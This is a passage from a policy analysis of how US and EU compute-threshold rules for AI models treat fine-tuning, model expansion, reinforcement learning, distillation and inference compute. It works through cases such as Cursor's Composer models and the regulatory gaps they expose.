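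French firms risked little by misreporting their headcount on tax forms. The figure didn't affect their taxes, a false one brought no tax penalty, and labour inspectors relied on other definitions of size. Yet employees and unions often had no other figure to go by. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49. AI developers likewise calculate their own training compute, so a cluster of declared totals just under 10^26 could come from smaller runs or from undercounting. Only records of the computing itself would show which.

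## Fine-tuning and other training added to an existing model

A developer can also keep each run below a threshold by training a model in stages. Suppose it trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 4 × 10^25 of fine-tuning, meaning any further training of an existing model. Each stage is below the American threshold of 10^26, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model is covered only if the law adds the stages together.

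This mattered little when lawmakers wrote the first thresholds, because fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training run (pre-training). Fine-tuning now takes a larger share, so the wording of the counting rules determines whether some models cross a threshold.

### How the laws count later training

Executive Order 14110 applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. It did not mention fine-tuning, and Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that it was unclear whether the computing power used for fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. The order required the Commerce Department to define more detailed technical conditions, which could have settled the question. The department had not done so by the end of 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

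California's vetoed SB 1047 mentioned fine-tuning, but it probably would not have covered the example above. The bill would have covered models trained in a run of more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis, it would also have covered models "created by fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million.

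The starting model therefore already had to be covered. Adding 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 would have produced a new covered model, but adding 4 × 10^25 to one trained with 8 × 10^25 apparently would not have, unless a court had read "trained" in the main definition to include every stage of training.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 51 applies the threshold to the "cumulative" compute used in training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the articles, includes compute used for all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and lists fine-tuning as an example. Pistillo and Villalobos thought fine-tuning therefore probably counted, but weren't sure whether small amounts did.

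The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answered most of this. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and always the compute that directly updates its parameters. They need not count:

- tests that only measure the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming
- experiments that fail and whose results the provider discards
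- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour behind its better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. The general rule seems to include this compute, since the model could not learn without the attempts.

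Under the guidelines, any later training by the same provider or on its behalf, such as by a contractor, also counts toward the model's total, even after release. A provider that releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP must keep counting, and must notify the Commission if updates will take the total past 10^25. This rule is open to some dispute because Recital 111 refers only to work before deployment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

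Providers may estimate their totals with an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure, as long as they use their best judgement. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25. Providers may not use this margin to pick the lowest number in the range, but close to the threshold it will be hard to tell a deliberately low figure from an imprecise one.

California's current law has the clearest wording. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, the count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so the model in the example is covered. A developer might argue that "material" excludes trivial fine-tuning, but this would matter only for a model already very close to 10^26. The definitions in New York and Illinois are nearly identical.

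A developer can now cross the threshold through routine updates. If it starts with a model trained using 6.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^25 every quarter, the fourth update takes the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Outsiders may not notice, because public estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. A model that a public database lists at 9 × 10^25 operations could already be above the legal threshold.

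### The 15 percent proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the law count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model, in one round or in several added together. Counting all fine-tuning would cover more models than any regulator could track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed over a million, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos also thought it undesirable to count the training that aligns a model with human preferences.

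The 15 percent figure is based on the smallest fall in loss that they consider detectable, which is 2 percent. By their scaling law, a fall of that size takes 14.4 percent more compute, since 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144. They round this up to 15 percent to avoid false positives. They consider fine-tuning on a larger scale to be retraining.

Under this rule, a base model trained with 8.7 × 10^25 operations reaches 10^26 if further training adds 15 percent. A smaller base model needs a larger percentage increase, such as 100 percent for one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

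Pistillo and Villalobos also write that models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26 under their proposal. This doesn't follow from the 15 percent rule. Adding 15 percent to such a model gives about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to add 8.5 × 10^25, or 5.7 times the original run. Pistillo and Villalobos may have taken 15 percent of the threshold, which is how much fine-tuning would count for a base model near 10^26, and used it as the size of the base model.

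They use the 1.5 × 10^25 figure to argue that regulators could cope, since fewer than ten developers had trained a model that large. The argument still holds after the correction, because developers would be covered only if later training also took their totals past 10^26, and most of them would not have met that condition.

A more serious problem is that the rule creates a new loophole. A developer could train a base model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, add 14 percent more, and have an uncovered model at 1.13 × 10^26, although a model trained with that much compute in a single run would be covered. The laws in force avoid this because they set no fixed minimum for added training.

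Loss is also a poor measure of what fine-tuning does, because it averages over all kinds of text, while fine-tuning often makes a model much better at one kind of task. Fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the original compute in all of Pistillo and Villalobos's examples, including Google's mathematics model Minerva, yet some of the models improved considerably on narrow tasks. They also cite a report that one training method improved performance drastically with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. A 15 percent rule can help find developers who are retraining a whole model, but it would miss one who uses little compute to make a model much better at something dangerous.

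### Enlarging a trained network

A developer can enlarge an existing model before training it further. In this method, called model expansion, the developer copies a small model's trained parameters into part of a larger network, fills the rest with parameters that are either derived from the old ones or newly initialized, and then continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch.

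Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute needed to reach the same performance. One method saved 76 percent on DeiT-B, an image model, 60 percent on a small GPT-style language model, and 39 percent on BERT-Base, a language model from 2018. Another method saved 45 percent on BERT-Base and 22.5 percent on GPT2-Medium. All these models are thousands of times smaller than those near the legal thresholds, so the savings at 10^26 FLOP could be quite different.

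If the savings held, a developer staying just under 10^26 operations could match a model trained from scratch with 1.25 × 10^26 at the low end and 4.2 × 10^26 at the high end. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest halving the thresholds for expanded models, to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. Allowing for the largest savings would mean lowering them to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24.

The developer gains less if the law also counts the small model's training. The European Commission's guidelines require this whenever a provider starts from existing weights, and California's wording about modifying a preceding model suggests the same rule. The 22.5 percent saving in compute came from reusing a trained model half the size of the final one. If that smaller model was trained on as much text as the larger one needed, its training took about half the compute of training the larger one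 from scratch, and counting it would more than cancel the saving. Expansion helps a developer stay below a threshold only when training the small model takes little compute, as in one experiment where it took 1 percent of the total.

The saving that remains after counting all the compute is a real improvement in efficiency, which Heim and Koessler would class as ordinary algorithmic progress. If regulators lowered the threshold for this one technique, they would be treating it differently from a better training algorithm that saved just as much compute. They would also have to keep estimating how much each new technique saves.

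### Reinforcement learning takes a growing share

Citing a 2023 paper, Pistillo and Villalobos write that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. These figures were already going out of date, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in all later training (post-training). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

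Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. Post-training would then rise from 1 percent to 10 percent of pre-training. A model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in total now takes about 1.1 × 10^25, slightly above the European threshold and far below the American one. The estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks, so the factor of ten could be quite wrong, particularly outside mathematics and programming.

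This affects the thresholds more than the counting rules do. In California, even a law that counts every operation will not cover this model, although the model performs as well as one that would have been covered. The later training in the example also stays below 15 percent of pre-training, so the 15 percent proposal would leave it out.

The compute used for post-training grew quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate it would rise from 1 percent to 100 percent of a fixed pre-training budget in eight months, so Epoch AI expected the pace to last little more than a year. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase raises the whole training budget more than fivefold.

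The highest shares of compute from added training published in 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pre-training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a large collection of mostly code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks designed to resemble real sessions with its product. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base.

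Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the next version, from May 2026, started from the same base. According to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of that model's compute.

| Model | Original training | Later training | Later training as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical language model before late 2024 | 99% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Epoch AI's example with reasoning techniques | 91% | 9% | 0.1 |
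| Composer 2, March 2026 | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 15% | 85% | 5.7 |

The two Composer models are probably not typical. Cursor did not train the base model, so it could use its whole budget for later training, part of which was continued pre-training instead of reinforcement learning. A company that trains its own base model would probably divide its compute more evenly. Still, the figures show that later training can be most of the total, and a law that ignored it would leave out at least three quarters of the compute used for these models.

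Reinforcement learning also makes it easier to stop just short of a threshold. A developer plans the size of a pre-training run months ahead but can extend reinforcement learning in small steps, checking the total compute used so far as it goes.

### When one company trains the base and another modifies it

Many companies now build on models that others have released. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if it changes the original significantly. As an indicative test, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, stresses that this test applies only to downstream companies, so the original provider cannot use it to claim that its own retraining falls below the one-third threshold.

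A company that exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. If neither the original nor the modified model has systemic risk, the company's duties are lighter. It must document its changes and the data it used, but need not redo the original provider's documentation.

The one-third limit rises with the compute used to train the original model. Someone modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP can add up to 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, without becoming a provider under this test. The European Commission defends a relative limit by arguing that training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be stricter for those who modify large models.

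A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, knowing that figure raises the threshold thirtyfold, to 10^26.

The test leaves a small gap for base models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another, acting independently, adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the modifier isn't a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original company's model is still at 8 × 10^24, so neither company clearly has duties for a model above the threshold. If the modifier adds 4 × 10^24 instead, it becomes the provider. The guidelines count the compute behind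 reused weights, so its total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies.

The gap exists only for base models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the combined training compute can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue in a particular case that a smaller modification was significant.

In July 2025 the European Commission expected few modifications to meet its one-third test at first. Composer 2 exceeds the one-third line ninefold. Whether it also passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on how much text Moonshot used to train the base model, Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters on each token, so at six operations per parameter per token, it alone would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 52 trillion tokens. Composer 2, with four times the base's compute, would reach that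 level if the base had trained on about 13 trillion. Meta used about 15 trillion for a much smaller model in 2024, and the largest figure among the Commission's examples is 36 trillion. Composer 2 is therefore probably above the European threshold and its base below it.

Cursor could reply that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it would not help with taxes or write poems, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The guidelines count code as text, but exclude a model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. A model built on a general base may keep more of its general ability than its makers advertise, so testing would probably be needed to settle the question. The Decoder says Cursor used an existing base because it can't match the billions that larger rivals spend on their own models, and does not suggest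 that Cursor was avoiding regulation.

California's law is less clear about who is responsible. It counts compute from every training stage when it defines a covered model, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" on that model. If one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes the result a covered model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on a literal reading nobody has duties for that model.

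A court might avoid this result by attributing the whole total to the company that modified the model, because the definition of a developer refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original training run. That reading fits the law's purpose better, but fits the words "the person has used" less easily. It is also unclear whether compute is combined across companies under common ownership. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates, as AGORA's copy shows, but does not mention them in the compute test. The same questions probably arise in New York and Illinois.

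Williams and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, think regulators should be slow to impose duties on companies that modify models, and should start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers. This makes sense for the thousands of people who fine-tune a model cheaply and may not be able to assess its risks, but less so when the modifier does most of the training. For example, Moonshot could hardly have tested in advance for abilities that Cursor would later add with three times as much compute.

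Putting the duties on whoever modifies a model works only if regulators know which base model was used. Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2. The Decoder reports that the connection came out after Moonshot staff examined Composer 2, and Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot then confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had used its model under an authorised commercial partnership.

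## Distillation and training on another model's outputs

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5's weights, and under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train reused weights counts toward the new model's total. In distillation, a developer instead trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student is a separate network with its own training run, so its total usually leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

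### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer gives a trained teacher model a large set of prompts, collects the answers and throws away the poor ones. It then trains a student model to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it would with ordinary text. A developer that runs the teacher itself can also record the teacher's probability for every possible next token and train the student to match those probabilities. In another variant, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores each token.

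The student learns faster because these outputs contain more useful information than ordinary text. A sentence from a book shows only one next word at each point, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have fitted almost as well. The gain can be larger for hard problems. A model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning may need many attempts to find one good solution, but a student can start from solutions that the teacher has already used compute to find.

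Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which may then outperform them. Reincarnation is a broader term for reusing earlier agents to train a new one quickly.

### How much compute it saves

The early evidence comes from small models. Pistillo and Villalobos used results from MiniLLM, a 2023 distillation method, to compare student models with models trained without a teacher. The best students matched the other models with 60 percent less compute. At that rate, a student trained with just under 10^26 operations would match a model trained from scratch with 2.5 × 10^26. However, this is weak evidence about distilling a frontier model, because MiniLLM's models had at most 13 billion parameters and the students had already been through ordinary pre-training.

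Pistillo and Villalobos also give a higher figure, a saving of up to tenfold, based on examples such as these:

- Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, and DistilBERT is 40 percent smaller.
- MiniMA learned from LLaMA2-7B with a fiftieth of the compute.

They infer from these size comparisons that a developer could match or even exceed a teacher's abilities with a tenth of the compute. This doesn't follow, because a smaller model is not necessarily as capable as its teacher. Orca, for example, trailed GPT-4. The student's compute should instead be compared with what a model of the same ability would need if trained from scratch, which Pistillo and Villalobos call "adjusted compute" and which the size comparisons don't measure.

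The reinforcement learning results do compare the training needed to reach equal performance. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and eventually performed 42 percent better. Reincarnation reportedly reduced training by a factor of 10 to 15 for matching the earlier agent and 2 to 5 for surpassing it. These agents acted in simulated environments such as video games, and the figures exclude the compute used to train the teachers.

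In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using distillation to train a smaller language model to reason at length. It trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. On a programming test, it scored 57.2 percent and R1 scored 65.9 percent. When DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning on the same base model instead of distillation, the resulting model solved only 47 percent of the mathematics problems.

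Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models also gives the computing time. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 percent on the same competition with reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 chip-hours, and 74.4 percent with distillation from a larger model, which took 1,800. Distillation thus produced a higher score in about a tenth of the computing time, but the comparison covers only the last stage of training. The model had already gone through pre-training, which takes far more compute.

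The most useful study of distillation in pre-training is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple. They trained teacher and student models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training when a teacher already existed or would serve many students, though ordinary training caught up once the student had enough data and compute. If a developer had to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training worked better. A teacher that was too strong for its student could make the student worse.

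Much of the saving from distillation therefore comes from not counting the teacher's compute. Leaving it out is reasonable for a company deciding what to do with a teacher it already has. But for a regulator using compute to estimate capability, a distilled model's total is too low, and nobody has measured by how much at the scale of the legal thresholds.

### What the European Commission counts

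Pistillo and Villalobos, writing before the guidelines, concluded that the AI Act did not address model reuse. This was slightly too strong, because Recital 111 counts the compute used for "synthetic data generation". Synthetic data is data produced by a model, including a teacher model's answers.

The European Commission's guidelines do not require a provider to count the compute used to train the teacher model, but they do require it to count the compute used to generate the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute for outputs the provider discards. If the teacher generates 100 answers and the provider keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

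Counting the compute used to generate training text can add a lot to a model's legal total. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per teacher parameter, and training on it takes about 6 per student parameter. If the teacher is ten times larger than the student, each token takes 20 operations per student parameter to generate and 6 to train on. A student trained only on such text, using each token once, would have a legal total 4.3 times its own training compute, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP after 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own training. If the provider kept only one in ten of the generated answers, the legal total would be 34 times the student's own training compute.

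In practice, developers mix synthetic text with ordinary text and often reuse the synthetic text, so generating it usually adds less compute. But the rule still makes heavy distillation a poor way to stay below the European threshold.

The exception for public data may leave a gap. The European Commission made the exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public text, which is a fair reason for a company that collects text from the web. Read literally, though, the exception also covers a provider that generates a dataset, publishes it and then trains on it. Few providers would do this just to lower their compute total, because they would be giving competitors the same data.

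Lawyers have read the guidelines differently. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider distilling a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take that model's compute into account. A small student of a large teacher would then be a general-purpose model regardless of its own training compute. But the guidelines' annex says providers need not count compute used to train distillation teachers, and for models without systemic risk it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters.

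DLA Piper's reading has some support elsewhere in the guidelines. The European Commission defines a model broadly because distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Whatever a provider develops from a large pre-training run belongs to the same model's lifecycle. On a broad reading, a student that a company distills from its own model is a later version of that model. The teacher's compute would still not count toward the student's total, but the teacher's duties might also apply to the student.

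### The clause New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered any model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model that passed its compute and $100 million cost tests, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. It set no minimum number of training operations for the distilled model.

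The definition was narrow in several ways. It applied only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from given answers, so a developer could have argued that it did not cover reinforcement learning in which the teacher scores the student's answers. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a much weaker student might not have qualified. The teacher also had to meet the compute and cost tests, so the clause did not cover a model distilled from a student.

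The March 2026 amendment removed the clause from the law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's counting rule and does not mention distillation.

California's SB 53 doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data either. In AGORA's copy of the law, the compute total includes later work that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Distillation does not modify the teacher, so the teacher's training compute almost certainly doesn't count toward the student's total. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate the data counts. The statute lists what the total "shall include", and a regulator could argue that the list is incomplete and that generating training data is part of training.

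Illinois uses the same rule, according to the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly and Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed act. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, defines the count in nearly the same words and adds nothing about teacher models. If it became law with that definition, it would leave the same gap.

### One student under each rule

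Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data with it. That is enough for about a trillion tokens if the teacher uses a trillion parameters per token. The company then trains a student model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | What it counts for the student | Total (FLOP) | Is the student covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, private data | Student and data generation | 10^25 | Not presumed, because the total must exceed 10^25 |
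| EU guidelines, published data | Student only | 8 × 10^24 | Not presumed |
| California, Illinois, New York as amended | Student, possibly data generation | 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 | No |
| New York as first passed | The teacher's status and the cost of both models | None needed | Yes at 2024 prices |
| A rule that also counted the teacher | All three | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes, in Europe and the United States |

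The student is exactly at the European threshold, and any further training or generation would put it over. Since the guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent, the company could not be sure which side it was on, and would be wise to notify the Commission.

Under the first New York version, whether a model was covered would have depended on chip prices. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training the teacher cost about $210 million and the student's final run cost $5.6 million, so both exceeded the dollar thresholds. By late 2026 the same runs would cost a little over $90 million and about $2.5 million, so neither model would be covered.

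The student's training compute is so far below the 10^26 threshold in the other American laws that adding the compute used to generate its training data would not bring it over. Only a rule that takes the teacher model into account would cover the student.

### A teacher that never leaves the company

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a possible loophole in which a developer trains an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model below the threshold. They note that this depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models.

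A developer that distills its own model still has to train a teacher of covered size. If a law covers unreleased models, the developer has duties for the teacher, and distillation avoids little. This is largely true of the American state laws. They apply to a company once it starts training the teacher, and they require large developers to manage and report the risks of using it internally. In New York, a large developer may not develop a covered model without filing its disclosure statement.

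Under New York's first version, generating data for a student model would probably also have triggered the developer's duties, because it would have counted as deploying the teacher. The duties began when a developer deployed a model, and "deploy" included the developer's own use. The exception for training or developing "the frontier model" seems to cover only the model in use, not a different one that learns from it.

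In Europe the answer is less certain. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a teacher used only to produce training data. But Recital 97 lifts the duties for an internal model only if, among other things, its use is not essential to a product or service for others, and a student sold to customers could hardly exist without its teacher's data. Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites research by Pistillo, which found that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. The broad definition of a model's lifecycle also favours covering the teacher, so the developer's argument seems weaker.

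Developers are unlikely to choose this arrangement to avoid a law. The teacher would cost $90 million or more, while complying would cost perhaps $1 million to $10 million, most of which they would still have to pay because of the teacher. Companies distil large models because small ones are cheaper and faster to run, and most students below a threshold are there for that reason rather than to avoid a law.

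The reply is incomplete, though, because California requires a transparency report only when a covered model is made available to third parties. Here the company keeps the teacher internal and the student isn't covered, so it owes no such report for either. The state receives confidential summaries about the teacher, but the company doesn't have to tell customers about the risks of the student, which is the model they use. California's definition of catastrophic risk also requires an incident involving a covered model, so it would exclude harm done by the student alone.

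A developer below the revenue threshold would escape more, because for an unreleased teacher it mainly has to report critical safety incidents.

Regulators also have to know that the teacher exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run or had not used distillation to get around a threshold. Hiding the teacher would be misreporting where the law requires disclosure, but outsiders would have little evidence of a model that was never released.

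### When both models are below the threshold

A developer might instead train a teacher with 9 × 10^25 operations and a student with another 9 × 10^25. The runs total 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but no American state law adds them together, because they produce two models. The same arrangement at a tenth of the size would work less well in Europe, where the compute used to generate private data could push the student's total past 10^25. If neither model crosses the threshold, the duties tied to it don't apply, whether the company trains the models, uses them internally or sells them.

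Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the student could match a larger model that would have crossed the threshold. This is unlikely with plain imitation, because the student mostly learns to do what the teacher does. The DeepSeek student, for example, was well behind R1. If a student is no better than its teacher, it is also no more dangerous, and lawmakers had already chosen not to cover the teacher.

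A student can do better if it learns from several teachers with different strengths, or only from the best of many attempts. The kickstarting result shows that a student can surpass its teacher, at least in simulated environments. A developer could then repeat the process, with each student teaching the next. The European rule would count the compute used to generate each new student's data, including the discarded attempts, toward that student's total, while the American rules might count none of it.

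### Training on a competitor's outputs

When the teacher belongs to another company, each company's duties depend on its own model. The teacher's developer has the usual duties if its model is covered, and a competitor's use of the outputs doesn't change them. No law in force requires the student's developer to count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

In Europe, a developer that trains on another company's model outputs must count the compute used to generate them if they aren't public, even though the operations ran on the other company's chips. The guidelines make no exception for outputs that a provider buys. This compute is hard to estimate because it depends on the size of the teacher model, which commercial developers often keep secret.

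In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and the model used a trillion parameters per token, both of which are guesses, generating the answers took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the European threshold. With answers five times as long, it would be about 3 percent.

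Counting these operations would therefore rarely change whether a student model is covered. The total also stays the same if the developer broke the teacher's terms of use. If the exchanges made the students much more capable, most of the compute behind that gain was what Anthropic used to train Claude, and the laws count that compute only toward Claude.

The clause in New York's first version would have applied to a model distilled from another company's model, since it did not require the same company to own both. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training covered models. A small company that distilled a competitor's model for $6 million would have produced a covered model without having any of those duties.

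### Rules that follow the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. This would cover students of unreleased teachers and students trained on a competitor's outputs, but not cases where the teacher and student are both below the threshold. The rule also needs a lower limit, because web text now includes so much writing by large models that almost any new model learns from a covered teacher to some extent. New York tried to exclude such cases with its $5 million floor and its requirement of similar capabilities.

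Pistillo and Villalobos's second remedy is to divide the threshold by ten for models that use distillation or a related technique, giving 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The student model in the worked example would far exceed the new EU threshold but not the US one. At the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24, and thought regulators could oversee that many. They also acknowledged that the number could grow quickly, because distillation takes few resources (a team of six made Orca).

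The tenfold reduction assumes the largest saving found, and it would apply equally to a developer that distilled a whole model and to one that used a few thousand synthetic examples. Because synthetic data is now common in training, the lower threshold would in effect apply to nearly every developer. A rule based on how much of the student model's training came from a teacher model would be fairer, but regulators would need records of the training data as well as the compute.

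## Spending computation when a model is used instead of when it is trained

A developer can also train a smaller model and have it use more computation on each question. No threshold in force counts the operations spent on inference (running a trained model) to answer users. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays below the American threshold even if a customer runs it for a month on one problem.

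### How extra computation improves an answer

A model uses about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Ord (2025) estimates more roughly, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, that an ordinary query to a GPT-4-class model takes about 10^15 FLOP.

One way to spend more computation during use is to let the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Every new token can build on all the earlier ones, so the model can split a problem into steps and correct its own mistakes. Developers usually have to teach a model to use the extra length well through reinforcement learning, which counts as training.

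Another way is to run the model many times on the same question. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63 percent chance of at least one right answer, and 300 give it 95 percent. Scores on real tests rise more slowly with repeated attempts, because the tests include problems on which the model's chance is close to zero and repetition hardly helps.

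The developer then needs a way to pick the right answer from the model's attempts. It can test a program, and for a calculation it can take the most common result or have another model score the attempts. There is often nothing to check an essay or a business plan against, so the developer may miss a good answer among the bad ones. Ord expects extra inference to help most where people can verify a solution objectively, and on tasks that take people a long time.

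AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, played much better when it used more computation to choose each move. According to Ord, its trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves directly, about the level of a professional. When the program used the same network to search through possible moves before each turn, its rating rose to 5,185, far above any human player. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules determine who has won.

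### Exchange rates between training and inference

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute per request can reduce training compute by a factor of about 100 without losing performance. Gains usually level off after that, but in mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal inference compute can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At these rates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, could match one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and code, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP might be enough.

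The rates come from a 2023 report that Villalobos wrote with David Atkinson. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate them with two sets of repeated-sampling experiments. In data from AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming model, ten times as many samples helped as much as five times the training compute. In data from the 2024 study *Large Language Monkeys*, a thousandfold increase in inference on a programming test cut the training compute needed by a factor of a little over 100. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure an exchange rate. The data also predate models trained to reason at length.

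Ord gives an example in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. He takes his exchange rate between training and inference compute from the same 2023 report, so the example isn't independent evidence. He also notes that with current methods, performance often reaches a plateau that extra compute can't raise.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also found a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute on three science and mathematics tests. That saving comes from both longer answers and the reinforcement learning behind them, so it overstates the effect of extra inference alone.

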